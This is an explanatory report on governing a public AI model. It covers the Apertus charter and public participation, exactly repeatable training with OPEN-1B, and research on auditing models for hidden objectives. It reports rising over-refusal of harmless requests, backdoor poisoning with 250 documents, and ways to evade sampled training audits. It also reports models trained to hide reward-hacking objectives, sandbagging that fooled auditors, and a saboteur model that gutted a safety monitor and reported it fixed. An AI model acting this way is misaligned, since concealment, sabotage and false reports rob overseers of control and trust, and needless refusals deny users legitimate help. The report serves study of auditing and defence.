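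A similar trade-off appeared in version 1.5. Xu and colleagues tested the models on requests that resemble dangerous ones but are mostly harmless. During post-training, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent and the larger model's from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Some of the requests deserved refusal, so these are not error rates. Most of the increase came from general preference training, before the charter stage. Nobody had asked Swiss residents how many useful answers they would give up for extra safety.

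### The promised public revision

In 2025 the team said it planned to open the charter to other institutions, communities and the public through a "democratized process". By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had done so. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, calls the charter by a new name, the Apertus Charter, but mentions no new text. Three months later, Xu and colleagues still referred to the charter introduced with version 1.0.

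Schlag's slides from May 2026 describe the charter as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". That description is more accurate than "shared Swiss values" until the public has had a chance to change the charter.

Users may also gain some influence through feedback. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton will pass feedback from users of its AI assistant, Lumo, to the Apertus researchers. This feedback can expose bad answers, but it comes only from Lumo users who choose to send it, and the researchers decide how to use it.

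### Giving citizens more of the work

Other projects have asked citizens to do more than approve a finished text. Anthropic let Americans write principles for a model, OpenAI asked people in many countries to rank possible answers, and EPFL, one of the two universities behind Apertus, held a citizens' assembly on AI.

| Exercise | Participants | What they did | Who could ignore the result |
|---|---|---|---|
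| Swiss AI Charter survey, 2025 | 163 Swiss residents | Rated 11 finished articles | The Apertus team |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Wrote principles and voted on them | Anthropic |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and explained their choices | OpenAI |
| EPFL citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | Deliberated for four days and wrote 20 proposals | Swiss authorities and everyone else the proposals addressed |

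*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The organisers kept statements that had support across the groups, merged similar ones and reworded them for use in training. About half of the resulting charter overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The new charter put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

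Anthropic then trained one model on each charter. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's charter showed less bias in nine social categories. Anthropic kept its own charter, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

The method also left the hardest disagreements unresolved. One proposed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the organisers dropped both. The final text therefore offered a model little guidance on questions that depend on which should come first.

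OpenAI's exercise came closer to testing such conflicts. *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes how participants ranked four possible answers to contested prompts and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's charter. Where the two differed, staff drafted possible changes to the charter. Someone who ranks answers to the question about assisted suicide has to choose between autonomy and protection in a particular case, whereas respondents to the Swiss survey only ranked the principles in general.

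OpenAI adopted some of the changes and put off or rejected others. For example, it kept its limits on political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass persuasion. That may be sensible, but it shows that the participants were only advisers. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the disagreements and decided which ones should count.

The EPFL assembly involved the fewest people but gave them the most time. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 by a lottery weighted to make the group more like the population in age, sex, education and politics. Over two weekends in November 2025, members questioned experts and politicians, picked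 five main issues and voted on the wording of their proposals.

The assembly's members asked for a federal AI office, lasting public funding for research, including Apertus, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. They also opposed letting AI make decisions for them, which fits Article 10 of the charter. But their task was AI policy in general, and their proposals do not mention the charter. EPFL did not use this panel of informed citizens to revise the charter, which guides its own model.

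EPFL also had an interest in the outcome because it helps build Apertus. One of its professors gave the introductory talk, which covered open models and Swiss projects. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and on average became more favourable to AI during the process. This does not prove that the organisers steered them, but an outside organiser would be safer for a panel on Apertus itself.

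In the earlier survey, 57 per cent of the 734 respondents reported high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 42 per cent for the Swiss authorities and 10 per cent for technology companies. This gives the Apertus team some basis for taking the lead. However, only about a tenth of those invited replied, and trusting universities to develop AI is different from authorising them to choose its political values.

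### The case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that more public participation in decisions about AI would often be a mistake. One of his objections is that most AI, such as a company's chatbot, does not need democratic approval the way the state does, because it cannot force people to obey. One reply draws on Furendal's argument for collective ownership, which is that managers of AI companies also make decisions that affect everyone, without any public mandate. This reply is stronger for a public model such as Apertus, which the state funds and public offices use.

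Himmelreich also considers much participation redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already govern technology on the public's behalf. These institutions have the power to act on Apertus's charter but have not used it. A citizens' panel would therefore not be redundant, although a parliamentary debate might serve the same purpose.

Participation also takes time and money, so people with plenty of both can end up speaking for everyone else. According to EPFL's figures, only 177 of the 7,000 people invited (2.5 per cent) were willing to give up four days. Of these volunteers, 49 per cent had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of survey respondents. The weighted lottery reduced the share to 37.5 per cent among the members. Careful selection can correct visible imbalances, but it cannot add the views of people who never reply.

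Himmelreich objects on moral grounds that participants may neglect problems they do not notice and people they do not think about. Public votes can do this, but experts have blind spots too. The lower bias of the model trained on Anthropic's public charter is some evidence that ordinary people do not necessarily make a model less fair.

He also doubts that participation is the right remedy for injustice. A group that a model treats badly needs enforceable rights more than it needs to take part in a workshop. Amsterdam, for example, consulted its Participation Council and then went ahead against the council's advice. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024), the philosopher Ting-an Lin takes a middle position. She finds that some forms of democratisation can reduce injustice, while others leave unequal power in place or reinforce it.

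Himmelreich would make the administrative bodies that govern AI more democratic rather than leave AI to its developers. For Apertus, this could mean a board that must publish proposed changes to the charter, answer objections and defend its decisions before parliament. A citizens' panel could advise the board, which would have to explain why when it rejected the panel's advice.

### When the government sets the values

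Giving elected politicians more say over a model creates a different risk, because the government of the day could rewrite the model's values to suit itself. The United States has already used its buying power to influence private models. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay for taking the model out of service.

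Supporters of the order point to real failures. In 2024 Google's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of historical figures who had been white, and the company apologised and suspended the feature. The order cites this as a case of developers putting a social goal above accuracy. Its supporters also argue that any customer may decide what to buy, and that taxpayers should not fund political persuasion. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market. Developers can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or their written specifications. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that this was a light touch, because the order does not require or forbid particular answers.

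Critics reply that the order itself is not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias under that heading, but gives no example from the political right. A developer that wants federal contracts may have its model avoid these subjects as a precaution, even where there is good evidence to report. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so the change could affect everyone who uses the product.

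The disclosure rule would be useful under any government because it lets outsiders see what instructions a model received. The list of disfavoured ideas is more dangerous because the next administration could replace it with its own, and each would call the result neutral.

Public ownership could make such interference easier, because a minister in charge of a public model could order a new charter without having to negotiate with a private supplier. A sudden reversal is less likely in Switzerland than in the United States, because the largest Swiss parties govern together and the universities run their own research. But the federal government could still put pressure on the universities through their supervisory board, which it appoints.

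Some supporters of democracy would welcome that pressure. They might ask why a few researchers should be able to refuse when an elected government wants different values in a public model. The best reply is that people increasingly use such models to learn about politics, so a government that controls the models' answers can influence the voters who are supposed to judge it.

Countries with public broadcasters already face this problem. The Swiss constitution guarantees the independence of radio and television, although the law requires households to pay for the public broadcaster. A similar rule for a public model could let parliament set the model's general purpose and budget but forbid ministers to dictate its answers on political questions.

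Openness gives Apertus some further protection. Researchers could compare a rewritten charter with the old one and measure how the model's answers had changed. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier weights could keep using them, and no government could recall those copies. But most people would use whichever version their school, employer or local authority provided.

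## OPEN-1B: proving how a model was trained

Outsiders can read the training recipe for Apertus but cannot confirm that it produced the published weights. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a small language model whose training steps anyone can repeat on an ordinary computer with exactly the same result. No public body owns any part of OPEN-1B, but its method is relevant here because a state that pays for a model, or is responsible for one, may want to check the developer's account of what went into it.

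### Why a recipe is not proof

Suppose a contractor trains a model for a ministry and publishes the weights, the code and the training data, but leaves out a few hundred documents that made the model favour one supplier. A sceptic could not expose the omission by retraining the model, because the new weights would differ from the published ones even if the contractor had left nothing out.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, compares this with ordinary software. For more than a decade, projects such as the free operating system Debian have worked on "reproducible builds", in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. If someone has tampered with the program between source code and finished file, the copies differ. Hatta finds that no current standard for open AI guarantees that a model can be rebuilt exactly. The highest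 class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires developers to release the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but even that doesn't ensure that a rebuilt model will have identical weights.

The obstacle is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then adds 1.00 and rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

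Real chips keep more digits, but every training step contains a huge number of such sums. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip, while a conventional processor may add the numbers in order. The two machines finish the step with slightly different weights and start the next step from them, so the differences build up.

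Most training software has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't help an auditor who has a different machine.

### How Gensyn made each step repeatable

Gensyn wrote a library of mathematical operations, RepOps, which adds numbers in one fixed order on every type of chip. The library also removes other differences between chips. To calculate a × b + c, some chips round once at the end and others also round after the multiplication, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. It calculates each random number from a starting value (the seed) and the number's position in the sequence, because chips from different makers otherwise produce different random numbers from the same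 seed.

Gensyn developed this software for its main business. Its paper *Verde* describes a market where anyone can rent out computing power, from data centres to laptops, and where buyers need a way to check the work of strangers.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the auditor's computer processes different text. In ordinary training, the order of the text depends on how many chips share the work. Gensyn instead used the seed to arrange all the training text into one sequence of numbered 4,096-token windows. With R chips, chip r takes every window whose number has remainder r when divided by R. Window 30 goes to chip 30 in a cluster of 48 and to chip 6 in a cluster of 8, but it contains the same text in both cases, and the model learns from it in the same step.

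Each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its own windows, and the cluster averages the results. Standard software chooses the order of addition to suit the cluster's layout, but Gensyn's software adds the results of the eight chips in each machine in numerical order, then combines the machines' totals in fixed pairs. A single computer can therefore process the 48 chips' shares one after another and add the results in the same pattern.

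At every step the cluster also calculated a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a large amount of data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The hashes cover the text used in the step, the proposed changes, the weights, and the running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each change. Gensyn published the hashes for all 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step.

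To check step 1,234, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 1,200, runs the declared text through the training code up to step 1,234, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. If the developer had secretly added a document at that step, the weights would differ and the hashes would not match. The developer could instead publish the hash that training on the declared text would have produced, but then the hashes would not match at step 1,235, because the developer's own run started that step from the altered weights.

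Gensyn had some chance to test this during training because engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the cluster repeated some earlier steps, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of those steps to confirm that the restart matched the original run.

### What exact repeatability cost

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 Nvidia H100 processors, eight in each of six machines. The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training.

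Donaghy and colleagues report that training was about five times slower than with PyTorch, the standard library, tuned for speed on the same six machines. That figure excludes hashing, which added about six seconds to steps that mostly took 28 seconds. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch without it, so the full slowdown was closer to seven times. At PyTorch's speed, the training would have taken about four days. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing delay by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

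Gensyn limited the slowdown by doing most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. It also trained a comparison model in 16-bit PyTorch on the same text in the same order. By the end, OPEN-1B's average error (−log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct next token) was about 0.2 higher than the comparison model's, so it typically assigned the correct token about 18 per cent less probability.

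Before any post-training, OPEN-1B also scored lower on most tests than OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. The scores are out of 100.

| Test | OPEN-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.2 | 26.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25.9 | 26.9 |
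| Average of all the tests compared | 25.4 | 31.9 |

OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much text as OPEN-1B, which probably explains most of the gap. The difference is partly due to the slowdown, which limited how much training Gensyn could do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four answers per question, neither model did much better than guessing. OPEN-1B demonstrates a method, but it is too weak for a public service to rely on.

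### How many steps an auditor has to replay

Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take roughly 48 times as long as the original training, or more than three and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants many independent auditors to certify a few steps each until together they have covered the whole run. A government could buy the computing power instead, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calculates that a public verifier that repeated every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

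The cheaper option is to replay a random sample. If an auditor replays a share f of the steps and the developer tampered with m of them, the chance that the sample misses every altered step is

(1 − f)^m

If f is 10 per cent, a single altered step goes undetected 90 per cent of the time. The chance that 44 altered steps all go undetected is 0.9 to the power of 44, or about 1 per cent.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 altered step escapes | All of 10 escape | All of 44 escape | All of 250 escape |
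|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 64% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 1% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |
| 99% | 1% | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Sampling works well against widespread tampering, but the auditor has to replay 99 per cent of the run to have a 99 per cent chance of catching a single altered step.

The formula applies only if the auditor picks steps independently. With a checkpoint only every hundred steps, replaying whole blocks of a hundred takes less computation per step checked. A developer who knows this could put all 44 altered steps in one block, and a 10 per cent sample of blocks would then miss them 90 per cent of the time. More frequent checkpoints would make this harder but take more storage. The auditor should also draw the sample only after the developer has published all the hashes, so that the developer can't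 tamper with the steps that nobody will check.

### How little text a backdoor needs

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting one takes little text, so checking a small sample of training steps could miss it. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

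The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to about 420,000. A typical step of OPEN-1B's training used 4.7 million tokens. A dishonest developer could therefore fit all 250 documents into a single step, where they would make up about 9 per cent of the text, and a 10 per cent audit would probably miss them.

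But such a concentrated attack might not work. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed into a few steps. They suspect the model has to adjust its weights to poisoned text a certain number of times before it learns the behaviour. A developer who spread the documents over 250 steps would have a more reliable backdoor, but a 10 per cent audit would miss them all only about four times in a trillion. With 25 documents in each of ten steps, the audit would miss them all 35 per cent of the time. Nobody has established how few steps an attack needs, so a public owner cannot yet say what size of sample is safe.

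The experiments used simple behaviours, so a backdoor that makes a model favour a political party might need more or fewer documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean text weakened one of them.

### Earlier ways of checking a training run

Researchers had looked for cheaper checks before Gensyn, and most of them accepted that a replay would never match exactly. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, proposed that developers keep a log of checkpoints and of the data used between them. A verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and accepts the log if the results are close enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition, which must hold for every logged step:

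d(θ′, g(θ, x)) ≤ ε

Here θ is the weights before the step, x is the declared data, g is the training procedure, θ′ is the weights the developer reports afterwards, and d is the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε must be large enough to allow for rounding, and a dishonest developer can hide small changes within it. Gensyn's method in effect sets ε to zero.

Later researchers also found ways to forge whole logs. A forger could, for example, choose supposedly random starting weights that were already close to the finished model's, or invent training data that pushed the weights in the desired direction. Choi and colleagues responded with a method they call proof-of-training-data. The developer must derive the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing one character of one document then changes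 both, so a forger can't design data to fit a particular training path.

Their second test uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. They subtract the model's error on that text from its average error on text kept out of training. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, then slowly fade. By testing 1 per cent of the texts, a verifier can detect invented checkpoints, or data that the developer listed but never used, with about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for training.

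This test cannot find text that the developer left off the list, because the verifier does not know what to test for. Retraining a suspicious stretch can reveal added text, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount added in a few places would go undetected and that their method cannot yet detect planted backdoors. This is a serious gap because planting a backdoor takes so few documents.

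*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids most of Gensyn's slowdown. The method records a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step, while a program on the developer's own machines replays a random 1 per cent of the steps during training. In tests on models with up to two billion weights, this lengthened training by at most 19 per cent. The public receives a certificate and does not have to see the data, so the method would suit a model trained on medical or tax records.

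The tests caught nearly all harmful changes to the data, but the tampering was spread evenly over the run. Here too, a replay of 1 per cent of the steps would probably miss a single step trained on undeclared text 99 times out of 100. The certificate also depends on a sealed program that runs on computers the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it, whereas an auditor of OPEN-1B can run the replay on their own computer.

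### What a complete audit would still miss

Even if auditors replayed all 80,957 steps without a mismatch, they would know only that Gensyn trained the model on the data it declared. Souly and colleagues considered an outside attacker who puts poisoned pages on the public web and waits for developers to collect them. About 80 per cent of OPEN-1B's training mix is web text. If 250 of the 332 million documents in the collection were poisoned, every hash would still match, because those documents would be part of the declared data. Someone would have to recognise them as harmful. The published data would at least let researchers trace a backdoor to its source once they had found the trigger.

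The audit covers only pre-training, because Gensyn has not post-trained OPEN-1B. For a public model, auditors would also have to check post-training. Training on a fixed set of sample answers should be no harder to replay than pre-training. But in the later stages, the model writes answers and a judge model scores them, and a replay would have to reproduce every answer and score exactly. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method because its data do not exist before training starts.

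The whole audit depends on RepOps, a proprietary library. Auditors compare their results with Gensyn's by running Gensyn's own software, so an error or a hidden feature in it would appear in every replay. An auditor could repeat a step in PyTorch as a rough check, which would expose a large discrepancy but not a small one. For a public model, independent programmers should be able to read the library or write their own version of it.

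It is also unclear how well the method would work for much larger models. Replaying OPEN-1B's training requires storing ten bytes per weight (two for the weight itself and eight for the running averages), or about 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold. The larger Apertus model would need about 700 gigabytes, so only institutions with large servers could easily check it. If Gensyn's fivefold slowdown applied to that model, its 90-day training run would take well over a year.

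The slowdown might be smaller at that size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built software for exactly repeatable training of a far larger model "with minimal performance overhead", mainly to help find faults. Much of Gensyn's slowdown comes from making different kinds of chip produce exactly the same results. An inspector with the same chips as the developer would not need that, and could perhaps replay steps of a large model's training without the developer having to slow that training much. But outsiders cannot replay DeepSeek's training, because it has not published the data.

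### What a public owner could require now

A public body that commissions a model can already require the records needed for any later check: the exact order of the training data, frequent checkpoints that include the running averages, the training logs and a hash of every step. OpenEuroLLM, the European consortium, published much of this in December 2026 with its first official model, which has nine billion weights. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes checkpoints, logs, code and the data for the main phase of training, while the consortium is still preparing the data for the final phase. Auditors will need the final-phase data too, since a developer could add undeclared text then as easily as at the beginning.

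The owner could also make the developer deposit a hash of the complete dataset before training begins. This costs almost nothing and prevents the developer from editing the list of sources afterwards without being detected.

For a small model that will help decide people's taxes or benefits, a state could reasonably demand exact repeatability and replay every step. A training run like OPEN-1B's occupies six machines for a month, and replaying it would take about as much computing again. For a model the size of Apertus, a tolerance-based check plus a random sample of replayed steps is more realistic for now, although it offers little protection against a carefully concentrated backdoor.

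Where the data are confidential, the replay has to happen in private. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would license data to developers and check that they trained on nothing else, using either its own staff or outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early plan for policing large training runs, likewise expects developers to refuse to hand over their data and weights, and looks for ways to check a run without direct access to them.

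The contract should also specify what happens when a hash does not match. Gensyn has promised the public a way to find discrepancies, but nobody outside the company could make Gensyn explain one or withdraw the model. A ministry could refuse to pay for a model or deploy it until the developer had explained every failed step.

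## Searching a model for objectives hidden in training

A public owner with a complete and verified training record knows which text went into a model, but not what objectives the model learned. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors can discover such objectives. In this "auditing game", they trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to look for it.

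### How the researchers planted the objective

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, like the one that scored answers to most of the prompts in Apertus's post-training. A reward model predicts what people prefer, but it makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them by producing answers that score well but that nobody wanted. This is part of the reason language models flatter users.

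Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and scoring answers higher if they give a country's population in brackets. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's team planted the objective, and repeats the work on Meta's Llama 3.3 so that outsiders can study a copy.

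The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the mistakes, including accounts of a fictitious Oxford study. They then rewarded answers that exploited most of the mistakes, and finally trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. They left five mistakes out of the second stage, but the model learned to exploit those too, so it had learned something more general than a set of separate habits.

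### What the four teams found

Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an interface and failed to find it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that even tens of researcher-hours did not guarantee success. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result fits the idea that access matters.

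The successful teams looked inside the model, searched its training data and prompted it in unusual ways. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation. Someone who controls the exact text it receives can have it write the user's next message instead, or continue a third-person account of the assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues found that the user messages revealed something about the mistakes in 1.2 per cent of samples, and the third-person accounts did so in 11.4 per cent. Both rates were close to zero on the Llama copy, so an auditor cannot rely on the model revealing itself in these ways.

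### Sparse autoencoders

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features". In a common version, researchers train it to make this quantity small:

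‖x − (b + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the layer's list of numbers, dᵢ is feature i's pattern, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (never below zero), and b is a constant. The first term grows when the features reproduce x badly, and the second, weighted by λ, grows when many features are active at once. The result is a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and label it, for example, as "chemistry".

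Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder to their copy of the model and examined the 20 features most active where the model's answer begins. One feature, number 30277, was active when the model quoted a population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. According to the invented documents, reward models scored these otherwise unrelated habits highly, and the feature was also active on those documents.

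An auditor would have had more trouble with this feature because, in the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text. Someone who looked up its label might have dismissed it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew the answer in advance and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not. In the 2025 game, the autoencoder had been trained on the planted documents, which probably made the relevant features easier to recognise.

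### Searching the training data

Auditors can search training data by keyword or by meaning. To search by meaning, they use software that converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for text on similar subjects. The software then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

In one test conversation, the Llama copy explained that photosynthesis can reach an efficiency of "3.5% (or roughly 1:28 odds of converting light energy into chemical energy)". An auditor who noticed this odd phrasing and searched the training data for advice on writing percentages as odds would find documents stating that reward models score this higher, and would find the other 51 mistakes through those documents.

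Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, so that it could be repeated many times. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and data search found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and search by meaning mattered most to success. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this game, so the rates may overstate their ability.

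The search worked because somebody had written the objective down. If a model learns to flatter because human raters happened to prefer flattering answers, no document in the training data describes that objective. The evidence is spread across thousands of ratings that each look reasonable.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Kocher and colleagues look for what changed between two versions of a model. For each possible next token v, their method takes the score from which the model calculates the token's probability, and subtracts the old version's score from the new one's:

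Δ(v) = score after training − score before training

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. If further training taught a model to put chocolate in recipes, the score for "chocolate" may rise slightly even in an article about football. The change is too small to affect what the model writes, but it shows up in the counts across 30,000 positions.

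On the Llama copy, the most common tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 planted mistakes. They included "chocolate", "decimal" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the mistakes. Several of the top tokens were variants of "AI", the theme connecting all the mistakes. Texts in other languages produced tokens for colours, which matched a mistake about answers in Spanish.

Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list, but an auditor would have only the tokens. From "aluminum", "atomic" and "sodium", an auditor could guess that the topic is chemistry, but not that the model has learned to insert atomic numbers where nobody needs them. The method seems very useful as a low-effort way to decide where to look, which is how they recommend using it. The auditor also needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. The Apertus team published the weights of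 Apertus 1.0 from before and after post-training, so anyone could try the method on that model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single planted objective is a narrow test of methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviours that it was trained not to admit. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious, while others, such as scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only in certain conversations.

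An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access this requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | Control of the exact input | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Control of the exact input | 53.2% |
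| Completing an answer that the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | Control of the exact input | 51.6% |
| Conversations selected by Petri, an automated auditor | Chat | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make answers more honest | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The most successful methods worked without examining the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, though they made a difference in particular cases. Among the models easiest to audit, the agent found the scepticism about AI laws in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it found the scepticism in 15 attempts with each of two other methods in the table.

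How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Methods that use internal activity raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the hardest.

These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that interpretability tools were essential, but much of the difference may come from how well the agents used the tools. In one case described by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, a model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An autoencoder produced a feature for the "input/output format specifications" of programming contests, but the agent saw this clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles. Making models more honest led them to confess to faults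 they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and a stronger one might draw better conclusions from the same evidence.

Researchers disagree about this evidence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues call autoencoders promising because an off-the-shelf one found a relevant feature in a model it had not been built for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that tools tested on one kind of planted behaviour can create false confidence, since nobody knows which kind a future frontier model's behaviour would resemble. The second view currently has better support because it rests on 56 models and a measured success rate, while the feature in the Llama copy has not helped anyone win an auditing game.

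### People and automated auditors together

A human reviewer can recover evidence that an automated auditor loses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the five models. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. The model removed the list of warning signs the monitor looked for and reported the problem fixed.

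The auditor's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the software hid it by averaging the scores across thousands of conversations. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours. He was more than 97 per cent sure about each saboteur, but the harmless versions still looked bad enough that he could not confidently rule them out.

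These saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the test was easy. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, from December 2025, set auditors the harder task of finding models that deliberately perform below their ability. In a trial round, the auditors had 40 person-hours for five models, and the opposing team made little effort. In the real round, Kocher and colleagues report, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. A government that relies on tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release would have reason to worry about that result.

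### How much a clean audit proves

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than ones that develop naturally. Researchers add them in a short burst of extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's internal activity. An objective that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such concentrated trace. Auditors in an auditing game also know there is something to find, and the organisers can tell them whether they are right.

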